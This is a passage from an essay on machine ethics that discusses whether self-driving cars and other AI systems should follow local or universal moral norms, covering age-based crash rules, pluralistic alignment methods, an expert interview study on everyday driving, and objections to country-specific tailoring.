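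The theory of appropriateness doesn't directly settle questions about age. It focuses on who made the rule and whether the people who lose by it still accept the process. Germany's process, which produced a published report, an act and a decree, meets that standard fairly well, and another country could legitimately arrive at a different rule. The drawback is that if a legislature voted, by proper procedure, to let cars sacrifice the old, the theory would provide little basis for objecting unless the decision threatened social peace. Leibo and colleagues admit that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good", and give slavery as an example of a practice that people once considered appropriate. They also hope that people will choose AI systems that suit them, which may work for writing assistants but not for pedestrians, who can't choose which cars they encounter.

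In this case, the argument for banning the use of age is stronger than the argument against it. People whom an age-based rule would put at greater risk cannot opt out, and public support for such a rule depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The argument for ignoring the number of victims is much weaker, because a rule that saves more people can lower everyone's risk and has strong public support.

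### Can one system represent many views?

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to make a single AI system reflect the values of people who disagree. Leibo and colleagues describe several forms of it, using a classification by Sorensen and others. One kind of system answers a contested question with a range of reasonable views. Another lets each user steer it toward their own views. A third varies its answers so that together they match the spread of opinion in a population. A fourth approach combines contributions from many people into one answer.

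These methods work better for machines that talk than for machines that act. A chatbot can explain three views of euthanasia, but a car can't present a range of views about whom to hit. A car whose values users could adjust would raise all the problems of the personal setting. Matching the spread of a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey, but it's a strange way to make a decision. A car that matched the answers in the Moral Machine would usually spare the child but sometimes the pensioner, with chance deciding which.

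Combining people's views into a shared rule is more promising. In one experiment, people played an economic game under different rules for sharing money and voted on them, and an AI system learned from the votes to design a rule that won a majority among new players. In another, by Tessler and others, a language model drafted a statement of a group's shared position and revised it after members criticized the draft. A process like these could produce a general rule for every car, such as "don't rank people by age."

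Leibo and colleagues think stability depends more on whether people regard the procedure as legitimate than on how well it combines their preferences. They would rather have many systems under many authorities than one system that represents everybody. But everyone on a street has to live with the same rule for cars, so somebody still has to combine their views.

### Yielding, overtaking and local custom

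In everyday driving, the four positions conflict much less. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The researchers asked what a car should consider when planning a maneuver and showed the experts a video of an automated car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it.

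The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic rules. The researchers conclude that cars should adapt to local customs without compromising safety or the law. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because their discussion of local adaptation cites only two of the 18 experts. One, a social scientist in the Netherlands, wanted cars to learn regional habits such as who yields to whom. The other, an American safety consultant, said cars should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them.

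The same consultant would let a car depart from the posted speed limit to match the surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. So even the stricter of the two treated safety as the firm requirement, and valued the law largely because it usually serves safety. All the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom or Israel. Drivers in Jakarta or Lagos might disagree with them about which customs are useful and which are dangerous.

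The social scientist also explained why adapting to custom need not mean giving up shared values. Dutch and American cyclists may both want to avoid hurting anyone and still behave differently at a pedestrian crossing. Each group relies on others to know the local habit, and a car that doesn't account for it could cause the accident everyone is trying to prevent. In such cases, a universalist and a defender of local norms can agree on how the car should behave. They disagree about cases like the child and the pensioner, where the choice of norm determines who gets hurt.

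### Objections to tailoring by country

The most obvious objection to following local norms is that many people disagree with their compatriots. A national setting would impose the majority's preferences on millions who don't share them, and minorities would meet those preferences in every shop and hospital. The best reply is that no setting is neutral. A worldwide default also reflects somebody's norms, probably the manufacturer's, and imposes them on even more people. Leibo and colleagues argue that any decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and that a society has to keep the losers engaged. A company could use the country's norms only as a default and let users change whatever mainly affects themselves. That wouldn't work for a robot at a ticket desk, which serves everyone, so minorities would need firm limits on how it may treat them and somewhere to complain.

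CleanTechnica's *The Moral & Ethical Considerations Of Self-Driving Vehicles* raises the question of whether an owner should expect a car to make different choices in Albania than in Switzerland. For most driving, the owner clearly should, because human drivers already adjust to local speed limits and habits. Norms that protect the people nearby should depend on where the machine is. An assistant that only helps its owner write messages home need not adopt local manners when the owner travels. But it seems absurd for a pensioner's claim to protection to change at a border, which is a reason to leave such claims out of any local setting.

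Tailoring by country can also turn into stereotyping. A robot that guesses its owner's nationality from a face or accent, and the owner's wishes from that nationality, will insult people even when it guesses correctly. Leibo and colleagues warn that systems with access to age, sex or race can easily learn to discriminate, and that such information is private. But ignoring who people are can also be unfair. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that automated filters and human moderators both flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts, and that filters rate affectionate insults between drag queens as toxic. A system that understood the community would make fewer of these mistakes. The best response is to treat a person's country as a first guess and drop it as soon as the person indicates something else.

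Norms can also change during the fifteen years that a car may stay on the road. Opinions about moral dilemmas may be highly volatile over time, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), and the Moral Machine's published answers date from 2016 and 2017. Regular updates are the obvious remedy, but the systems could influence the opinions that the updates are based on. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* notes that people are more likely to think an act should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. If household robots everywhere served the eldest first, children would grow up thinking that this is what people do, and the next survey would record support that the robots had helped to create.

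Leibo and colleagues would collect feedback from many separate communities, so that no single system could shape the norm it is supposed to follow. Giving each local setting an expiry date would also help, because the company would then have to justify it again without just repeating the old survey.

The hardest objection to following local norms is that some are unjust. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for dull but necessary tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. An AI agent that learned an office's norms by watching who approves of what would start sending those tasks to women, and perhaps nobody would object. The researchers propose building systems in layers, with the company that provides the underlying model responsible for basic safety, ethics and law, and communities adapting the rest.

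This is the best reply available, but the difficulty then lies in the bottom layer. Leibo and colleagues discuss an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and say there is no single answer to whether the provider should stop it. They suggest that affected communities could help write the policy, but in the office, the affected community may already accept the arrangement. To stop the agent from following that norm, someone has to judge it unfair regardless of what people in the office think. Tailoring to local norms therefore needs at least a few limits whose authority doesn't come from local approval.
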